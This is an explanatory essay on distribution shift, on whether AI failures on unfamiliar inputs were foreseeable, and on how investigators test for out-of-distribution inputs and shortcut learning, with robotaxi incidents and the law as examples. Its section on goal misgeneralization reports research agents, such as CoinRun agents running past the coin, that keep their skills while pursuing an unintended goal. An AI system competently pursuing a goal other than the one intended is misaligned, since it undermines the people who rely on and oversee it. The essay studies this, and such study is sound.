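# Distribution Shift and the Foreseeability of AI Failures on Unfamiliar Inputs

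## Distribution shift and the claim that learning machines fail unforeseeably

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. It often explains why a system that passed its tests fails after deployment, and developers sometimes say that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Whether they are right depends on the input, the model, what the developer knew and what exactly the developer had to foresee.

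A minor incident raises most of these questions. On June 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. No cones closed off the street. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and first responders placed cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox identified no injuries. The company gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Zoox acknowledged that its software, installed on 105 vehicles, might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and said a review had found no similar event in the company's experience.

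On July 8, the date of Zoox's first version of that filing, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems in a different tone. The agency said it had documented multiple cases over several months of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to signals such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" the agency added, using the engineers' term for situations at the margin of what a system can handle.

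Both statements can be true, since Zoox was counting its own events and NHTSA was counting the industry's. The letter came eighteen days after the fire, so it does not prove that anyone had warned Zoox beforehand. The recall filing, however, shows that people at Zoox had thought about smoke and fire scenes before June 20. It describes the update as an improvement to an "existing capability" for detecting smoke, and Zoox also strengthened "existing operational measures" for keeping its cars away from active fires. The filing does not show what they had expected of their software in smoke this heavy. Zoox left the form's field for the cause blank, and it is still unclear whether smoke was scarce in the training data or something else went wrong.

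### What a test score measures

A machine-learning model gets most of its behavior from examples, while a conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the standard setting, developers collect many inputs, each paired with the right answer, such as a camera image labeled "smoke" or "clear". The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image into a guess. A training procedure compares the guess with the right answer, changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this across the collection.

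A model with enough weights can succeed at this by memorizing. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the problem with two students who prepare for an exam using old papers. One memorizes every past answer and scores 100% if the questions are repeated, but may freeze at a new one. The other has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and might score 90% either way. To find out whether a model has memorized its examples or learned patterns, developers keep some examples out of training and test the model on them. The usual method, as the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024) describes it, is to shuffle the whole dataset and split it.

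Shuffling a dataset before splitting it gives both halves the same mix of easy and hard cases and the same quirks of collection. The average error on the test half is then an unbiased estimate of the error on further inputs from the same source, meaning that it is right on average, though a given test may come out somewhat high or low. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* adds the condition that the test items must really come from the distribution of interest. For a robotaxi company, that distribution is the streets on which its cars will drive, but the shuffled dataset is at best a sample of streets where someone has already driven.

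Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives an example of how test results can badly mislead. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, with negative images from one public collection and positive images from another. The model does very well on the test, but it has partly learned to tell the two collections apart, for instance by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Because the test images came from the same collections, these differences help the model on the test too, and further testing on the same data would not expose the problem. The model does worse in a new setting where the images look different.

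The textbook term for the source of the training data is the training distribution: the pattern of inputs, with their relative frequencies, from which those data came. Call it P, and call the pattern of inputs in actual use Q. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats the effect as an extra term on top of the ordinary gap between training and testing. In words:

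error in use = error on the training data + (error under P − error on the training data) + (error under Q − error under P)

Developers can measure the first term directly and estimate the first bracket with the held-out test. That test gives them no information about the second bracket. To estimate it, they need data from Q or a well-founded assumption about how Q relates to P.

Suppose that one street scene in 10,000 under P contains heavy smoke, and that a model is correct on 99% of ordinary scenes but only 40% of smoky ones. Its overall accuracy under P is 98.99%, so its weakness on smoky scenes lowers its accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A random test set of 10,000 scenes would contain one smoky scene on average, and more than a third of such test sets would contain none. Suppose the company then deploys the same model in a district near a wildfire, where one scene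 in ten is smoky. Accuracy falls to 93.1%, and the unchanged model makes nearly seven times as many errors.

Specialists call this covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer itself changes, as when a city turns an ordinary lane into a bus lane that looks much the same. However, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new categories absent from training, so it helps to ask an expert witness which sense they mean.

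Distribution shift is a change in a whole stream of inputs, whereas an out-of-distribution input is a single input that the training distribution would produce very rarely or never. A system can receive one without any shift if it runs for long enough. In December 2023 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was under tow, facing backwards and angled across two lanes. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move, and called the scenario rare. It probably was rare, but Waymo had by then driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver, and an event that happens once in 10 million miles on average has a 63% chance of happening at least once over that distance. As the second collision illustrates, every car in a fleet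 shares the same weaknesses because they all run the same software.

A model may still work on unfamiliar inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that broad training data often help a model carry over to new settings, and a slightly different system might have handled the towed pickup correctly. But a good test score gives no assurance about kinds of input that the test did not contain. Developers have long known this, and introductory textbooks cover it.

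### Matthias's argument

If developers know that their tests leave this hole, can they still plead that a failure was unforeseeable? The best-known argument on their side comes from the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It drew little notice at first. The ethicist John Danaher described it to The Irish Times (2023) as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but by then it had become the starting point of a lively debate. Put as numbered premises, it runs:

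1. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its future behavior.
2. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if he or she had enough control over it, and such control requires being able to predict what the machine will do.
3. Nobody else has enough control over the machine either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to answer but nobody can fairly be held responsible. He thinks society could avoid such gaps only by giving up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic.

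Premise 1 is the one to examine, and Matthias gives several reasons for it. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read like a program, so its makers can only probe it with test inputs. Some machines also go on learning after delivery. His example is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving them waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. As Matthias puts it, the programmer passes part of the control over the product to the environment in which it operates.

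The point about continued learning applies only to some systems. A robotaxi fleet typically runs a fixed version of its software until the company issues a new one. What that version would do in a given situation is largely settled on the day of release, and the company could in principle have found out by simulating the situation. But the company does not know which of the countless possible situations to simulate. This limits prediction in a different way from the elevator case, and better testing can reduce the limit.

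Another of Matthias's examples is hard to reconcile with his first premise. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm, since the machine's limits were clearly known beforehand. That may be right, but then the excuse is that the designers foresaw this sort of error and made a defensible choice about it, so it can't also be that the error was unpredictable. Similarly, when he writes that "errors are unavoidable features of any reinforcement learning system" (one that learns by trial and error), he is confidently predicting how such machines will behave.

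### Foreseeing a kind of failure and foreseeing a particular one

Matthias addresses this difficulty in a footnote. He concedes that makers can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically. But he does not think a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" helps answer the question of responsibility, because it does not guarantee against errors.

Insurers can foresee how many houses will burn with almost no idea which ones. Suppose a company covers 100,000 houses, each with a one in a thousand chance of burning in a given year. If the fires are independent, the company should expect about 100, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the number will fall between 80 and 120. Yet for any single house, the best forecast is that it won't burn. The estimate of the total is enough for the company to set premiums, hold money in reserve and insist on smoke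 alarms.

The same distinction applies to AI failures. A *kind of failure* is a describable class, such as missing an obstacle of unusual appearance. A *particular failure* happens on one input at one time and place. Zoox could not have known that there would be a fire on that street on June 20, with that much smoke and no cones. It could certainly have known that its cars would sooner or later meet smoke at a fire, and its existing measures suggest that it did. Premise 1 is usually true of particular failures but often false of kinds. The argument therefore needs both premises to be about particular failures, and premise 2 would then say that people are responsible only for failures they could have foreseen one by one. Matthias's critics have good reason to doubt that.

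The comparison with insurance is imperfect in two ways. An insurer has decades of fire records, while the developer of a new system may have no record of how often it fails on unfamiliar inputs, and any rate the developer measures under the training distribution may not hold after a shift. Developers will therefore often foresee a kind of failure without being able to estimate how often it will occur. Also, "house fire" is a settled category, while a kind of failure can be described broadly or narrowly. The description "the software will sometimes make mistakes" is true of every system and doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix. Zoox's engineers could have worked out what to test from a narrower description, such as "the software may miss heavy smoke at a fire that nobody has coned off." Much of the disagreement about whether a failure was foreseeable is about how broadly to describe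 it.

### Where the law asks about foresight

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together. Legal responsibility needs separate treatment because the law can hold a developer liable in more than one way, and the role of foreseeability differs in each.

Negligence is the area of civil law that requires people to compensate others for harm they carelessly cause. The injured person must usually show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused the damage. The defendant is expected to guard against risks that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, and more care is required when harm is likelier or graver and precautions are less burdensome. Liability also normally extends only to foreseeable types of harm, though the form the harm takes need not be foreseeable.

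Product liability makes manufacturers, and often sellers, answer for harm from defective products. In many legal systems it is strict, which means the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. Foresight matters less under such a rule, and premise 2 to that extent describes the law poorly. Foresight still matters in many US courts, which judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. It also matters in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where a producer can generally raise the development-risks defense, which requires proof that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow the defect to be discovered.

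### The order of the inquiry

A court or investigator faced with a claim that a failure was unforeseeable should first check whether the input was unfamiliar to the model. If Zoox's training data turned out to contain many examples of smoke, a defense based on unfamiliarity would fail. The court or investigator should then look for the cause, because a model can fail on an unfamiliar input for an ordinary reason, such as a dirty sensor. The model may also have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Or it may have undergone goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one intended.

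Once the cause of a failure is known, the next question is what the developer could have predicted before release, and in how much detail. The answer determines which precautions were reasonable. A company can test its cars in smoke, slow them down when visibility drops, or keep them out of streets where a fire has been reported, even though it cannot prepare for one unknown fire on one day in June. The legal and moral rules come last because the same facts matter differently under each. Negligence depends mainly on the precautions, strict product liability on the defect, and moral judgment on what the people involved knew and chose to do.

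## Checking whether an input was unlike the training data

A developer who calls an input out of distribution is making a factual claim that an investigator can test against the data. The investigator should first identify what the developer says changed. Engineers write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the right answer, such as "smoke" or "clear". P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is the right one, and P(y given x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input.

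Covariate shift is a change in P(x) but not in P(y given x). *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes how this can make a credit model worse. Borrowers in given circumstances default as often as before, but the new applicants come from a part of the population that the training data barely covered.

In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, while the pattern of inputs that goes with each answer, P(x given y), stays the same. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose it flags every patient with either disease and nobody else. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 99% of its flags are right. In a hospital with 100 of each, half are wrong, although the scans for each disease look the same in both hospitals.

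Concept shift is a change in P(y given x). *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for diagnosing shift, gives the example of a change in the clinical criteria for sepsis, after which the same patient record may get a different label. The record can be entirely typical of the training data, so comparing inputs alone cannot confirm or refute a claim of concept shift.

The types of shift can occur together, and researchers have developed ways to separate them. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, under which the total change equals the change in P(x) plus the change in P(y given x). Estimating the change in P(y given x) requires correct answers for a sample of inputs from actual use. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the rise in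 a model's error in a similar way, then searches for subgroups where the rise is large but hidden by the average.

A change in the data may also come from a software fault rather than a change in the world. If a broken preprocessing step garbled a robotaxi's camera images, the images would be unfamiliar to the model, though the street might be ordinary. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate real changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. They reproduce both on older data with known answers to measure how much each affects the model's performance. In experiments with simulated faults in real datasets, separating the two generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance.

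### Searching for near neighbors

The most direct check is to look in the training data for the input or something close to it. For images, comparing pixel by pixel works badly because, as Vandenburgh points out, two X-rays of the same chest can have very different pixels if the patient moves a few centimeters. Investigators can instead use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content and style get similar numbers. They compute the similarity between the image from the incident and every training image, then inspect the closest matches by eye.

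In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched about 400 million web images used to train a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They looked for images similar to a set of test sketches that researchers had assumed were unfamiliar to CLIP, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of them. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest training image was only distantly similar, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate. But when the team removed the most similar images and retrained the model, it did nearly as well.

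*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a 2024 follow-up by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, largely explains why. The team labeled 19,000 images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier to sort the rest. Sketches, paintings and similar renditions made up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated version of the collection, and at least 6.4% of what remained after close matches were removed earlier. A model trained only on natural photographs did noticeably worse on renditions.

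An investigator can make the same mistake by searching only for close copies of the input. Zoox's training data cannot have contained the fire of June 20, so finding no match for it would prove little. It is more useful to describe the kind of scene, in this case heavy smoke on any street, and count the examples of it.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares a batch of training inputs with a batch of field inputs. The investigator reduces each input to a few numbers, compares how those numbers are distributed in the two batches, and calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least that large if both batches came from the same source. If chance would very rarely do so, the inputs have probably shifted.

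Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried many versions of the test on deliberately altered images. The best version detected 19% of the shifts when given 10 field images and 79% when given 10,000. The tests can also detect shifts that don't make the model less accurate, as they did when the researchers split photographs of objects by viewing angle. They even detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

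These tests compare batches of inputs, which is a bigger limitation for an accident inquiry. Rabanser and colleagues note that their method cannot determine whether any single input is out of distribution. It could show that a robotaxi's surroundings in June differed from its training data, but the image at the fire might still have resembled that data.

### Density estimates

An investigator can use density estimation to judge whether a single input was unlike the training data. This involves training a second model to assign each input a likelihood under the training distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats the judgment as a hypothesis test with a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution, and the investigator rejects it if the input's likelihood falls below a threshold.

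The scores can be badly wrong. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more likely than the photographs they had trained on. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traces much of this error to a bias toward simple images and proposes a correction. A frame full of gray smoke is also a simple image, so an uncorrected density model might well rate it as typical. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that a modern image generator also failed at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

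### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

The classifier method avoids estimating densities. It gives the ratio of two frequencies, how common an input is in the field divided by how common it is in training:

1. Draw equal numbers of training inputs and field inputs, and label each with its origin.
2. Train a classifier to predict the origin, leaving out the incident input.
3. Calibrate the classifier, so that about 95% of the inputs to which it gives a score of 0.95 really do come from the field.
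4. Score the incident input and convert the score s into a ratio, s / (1 − s).

Of every 100 inputs in the mixed pile that score 0.95, 95 come from the field and 5 from training. Because the investigator drew equally from both, such inputs are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as common in the field. If the samples are unequal, the investigator also multiplies this ratio by the number of training inputs and divides by the number of field inputs (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026, *KMM-CP*). With nine training inputs for every field input, the same score would mean that such inputs are 19 × 9 = 171 times as common in the field.

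Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry used this method to sort images in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024). They counted an image as outside the training distribution if it was more than five times as common in the new data as in the training data, which corresponds to a score above 0.83 when the two samples are the same size. The cutoff of five is a convention, and another expert could justify using ten.

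A high ratio does not mean that the input was missing from the training data. In the earlier wildfire example, one scene in 10,000 was smoky in training and one in ten in the field, a ratio of 1,000. If the developer had trained on ten million scenes, about 1,000 of them would still have contained smoke. Similarly, a ratio near 1 does not mean that such inputs were common in training. A pickup under tow at an odd angle may be equally rare in training and in the field, which would give a ratio of 1 and a score of 0.5. The investigator therefore needs both the ratio and a count of similar training examples from the neighbor search.

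Extreme scores need care because raising a score from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies the ratio by ten. Laghuvarapu and colleagues also warn that the ratios become unstable where the two sets barely overlap. Analysts often cap the ratios, and *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) calls for fixing the cap beforehand and reporting it. The classifier may also separate the sets by an irrelevant difference. If the company changed its cameras after collecting the training data, every field image might get a high score, even those of empty, sunny streets.

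### Four findings and what they do to a plea of surprise

The tests may show that the input was familiar and the model got it wrong. The developer then can't use unfamiliarity as a defense, but can still argue that the error rate measured before release was acceptable. A model can also make many errors on familiar inputs when their proportions change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model trained on photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If those proportions reverse, the model will probably do worse, even though its training data included plenty of outdoor cats.

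A rare input that was in the training data is a harder case, because rarity alone can make an input out of distribution. An expert could truthfully apply the term to smoke even if the developer's data included 1,000 smoky scenes. With that many examples, the developer could have tested the model on smoke, so it can hardly claim that it could not have imagined this kind of failure. Perhaps no employee ever looked at those scenes, which would explain why nobody knew, but a search would have found them.

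Waymo's towed pickup looks like a new combination of familiar parts. The training data very probably contained pickups, tow trucks and vehicles at odd angles, but perhaps never all of them in that arrangement. No developer can collect examples of every combination, since 1,000 familiar objects and conditions form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. A developer who claims to be surprised by a particular combination is therefore usually being honest, but is not very credible when claiming to be surprised that some odd combination turned up. Developers can at least test a sample of these combinations in simulation.

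Finally, the training data may contain nothing like the input. The plea is most likely to succeed in this case, but an input can be new to the model and still well known to everyone else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a model trained on daytime photographs that then receives nighttime ones, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) mentions dog breeds missing from a training set. The plea is much stronger if the input shows something that was new to people too, such as a type of vehicle that came onto the market after the software's release.

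### Where experts can go wrong

The result of a distance test depends on which features the expert compares. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily, and a distance test using those features identified the dogs barely better than chance. An investigator who uses the failed model's own features may therefore find that a strange input looks familiar. The team also found that the features best at exposing one set of unfamiliar images were worse at exposing others. An expert who chooses the features after seeing the incident could get almost any answer, so both sides should agree on the choice in advance and try more than one set.

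Experts also disagree about what "out of distribution" means. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors use the term only for inputs from a category absent from training, while others also use it for inputs with new styles or settings. By the narrow definition, a fire engine in heavy smoke is in distribution if the training data contained fire engines.

A worse mistake is to infer from a failure that the input was unfamiliar. When a model's makers do not disclose its training data, *OODBench* (2026), a set of test images for models that handle both pictures and text, counts images as out of distribution if the model's performance drops on them. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in computational chemistry, likewise says that whether a case lay inside a model's domain is "judged only after application". This may be workable for research,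 but it is circular as a defense, because any failure could be excused by treating the failure itself as proof that the input was unfamiliar.

Models do not reliably fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a detector flagged most of one set of radar images as outliers, yet the models classified them accurately. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reports more than 700 tests on materials with chemistry or symmetry absent from the training data. The models did well on most of these tests because most of the supposedly new materials lay in regions that the training data covered well.

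### The records and who holds them

These checks depend on records that usually sit with the companies involved.

| Record | Use | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| The training data for the exact software version, with labels and collection dates | Neighbor search, counts, classifier | Developer or its data supplier |
| Logs of what the developer filtered out, altered or added before training | Shows whether examples on file ever reached the model | Developer |
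| The incident input as the model received it, and the raw sensor recording | Separates a strange scene from a faulty sensor or preprocessing step | Operator, sometimes developer |
| A sample of ordinary field inputs from before the incident | Two-sample test, classifier | Operator |
| Right answers for that sample | Detects concept shift | Often nobody, until someone labels it |
| Test results, complaints and earlier incident reports | Shows which kinds of input had already caused trouble | Developer, operator, regulator |

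A robotaxi company may hold nearly all of this data itself. When a hospital buys a diagnostic model, the hospital typically has the scans and the vendor has the training data, so neither can run the classifier test without the other's data.

Sometimes the training data no longer exist. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists this among the ordinary reasons a company cannot retrain a model. Data gathered from the web can disappear even if the developer kept a full list of links. Broken or missing links left the 2023 CLIP study with only 377 million of the 400 million images in its collection. If a search of the remaining images finds no smoke, the missing 23 million may still have contained some. A developer can guard against this by archiving the data or, if that costs too much, the embeddings, which take up far less space and still allow a neighbor search years later.

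## Finding out why the model failed

Since models often handle unfamiliar inputs well, the investigator still has to find out why the model failed on this one. Apart from ordinary faults such as a dirty camera, the main possible causes are shortcuts, training data that don't determine the model's behavior on such inputs, and goal misgeneralization. These causes overlap, and a single failure can involve more than one.

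### Shortcuts

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. The model can learn to use any feature that helps predict the right answer, including ones the developer didn't have in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

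At least three rules fit those training images: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the right answer on a test set with the same layout, so that test set can't show which rule the model learned. Testing the model on a picture of a star in a moon's usual corner would help show whether it goes by position.

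Real photographs contain similar patterns. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model can classify most cows correctly by detecting grass but miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had long known of such cases under names like "dataset bias". They aimed to present many apparently separate failures of neural networks as symptoms of the same problem. From 2020, any developer could read in a well-known journal that a model with an excellent test score may have learned the wrong thing.

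### What the X-ray model had learned

The most thorough early demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The researchers trained a network on images from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and kept all the images from the third, in Indiana, for testing. They measured the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

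| New images used for the test | Score |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model scored far higher on images from the two hospitals together than on images from either one alone, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the patient and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. In Indiana, identifying the hospital did not help, and the model's score fell to roughly its score within Mount Sinai.

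The team trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token was not essential. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

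This shows that the pneumonia model could have used the hospital as a shortcut, but not that it did. To find out, Zech and colleagues built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but the rise at the other two hospitals is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

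Training on a single hospital would not have removed the danger. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's system stored its images with the colors inverted. A developer could have foreseen that a model might pick up on the scanner, but would have had to look at the images to learn about the inverted colors.

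### Models that tie on the test

In the X-ray study, using the shortcut raised the test score, so training favored it. Often the data favor neither using a shortcut nor avoiding it. D'Amour and many colleagues at Google call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training, such as the starting weights.

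The 50 models scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the spread was more than ten times as large. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. The team found a similar pattern in ten models for detecting eye disease. Their performance was close on images from the camera types in their training data but varied more on images from a type they hadn't been trained on.

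Another of their tests used photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The models' average accuracy was 25.9%, with a spread of only 0.2 points, yet two models gave different answers to 51% of the photographs on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects. Someone who had tested one of these models could therefore have predicted another's accuracy almost exactly, but would have been wrong about half the time if they had assumed it would give the same answers.

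Underspecification thus lets developers predict the kind of failure, but ordinary testing doesn't show which particular failure will occur. A developer who relies on the ordinary test is in effect picking at random from the models that score equally well on it, and can know this before release. The remedy is a stress test, which uses inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from another camera. Since the models' accuracy on pixelated images varied with the seed, developers need to run such tests on the exact version they intend to release.

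D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures that come from a mismatch between the training data and the task. They mention a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgment, a model needed to use it to get the best test score, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. The pooled X-ray data had the same defect.

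### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

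The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, and the agents had learned to go right.

An agent that always goes right will still hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Someone who looked only at the success rate might have concluded that the agent was aiming for the coin and missing it fairly often.

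Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent moved as skillfully as before but kept following the guide and was penalized repeatedly. It could observe the penalties, but in training, following had always led to reward.

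The two failures need different remedies. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, making an agent better at planning should help if it lacks ability, but may make things worse if it has the wrong goal, because it will pursue that goal more effectively. "Goal" here describes behavior. Shah and colleagues do not require the model to want anything, or even to contain a representation of the goal.

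They also show that an agent can cause the shift itself. In one of their games, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters on contact. An agent trained on games of 25 steps rarely experienced a world without monsters. In games of 200 steps it often destroyed them all, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem. Here the developers could have found the fault by letting the test run longer.

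### Whether scale and broader data have solved the problem

Most of these experiments used models that are small by today's standards, so a developer might argue that the results have little bearing on current systems. Recent evidence suggests that better data help a good deal and larger models help less.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match pictures with text. In their hardest test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could be misleading. The researchers scored each model on whichever combination it handled worst. Model size correlated strongly with accuracy on ordinary photographs (0.68), less with the worst-case score when there was one misleading feature (0.48), and hardly at all when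 there were two (0.05). Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on average in the car test, though some scored higher.

The amount of training data still mattered with two misleading features (0.41), and so did its quality. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% in the car test, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Some of that gap may come from differences in model design, but models trained on larger and better-filtered collections also did better when the design was held constant. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the results may not apply to them. However, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tested 15 large models on 124 misleading patterns in real images, found that even the best models of the time frequently relied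 on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before but somewhat lowered their overall performance.

Researchers in automated driving also treat the problem as unsolved. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a new training method because driving models exploit biases in their data as shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that adding language models has improved driving scores, but that it is unclear whether the improvement comes from better reasoning or new shortcuts in the language.

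In reinforcement learning, more variety in training can help a lot if it is the right kind. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun results by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. The 100,000 levels already varied in almost every other way, but that variety had not helped. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents still learned the wrong goal under a standard method of randomizing the training levels. Methods that select levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible result were more robust, but not completely.

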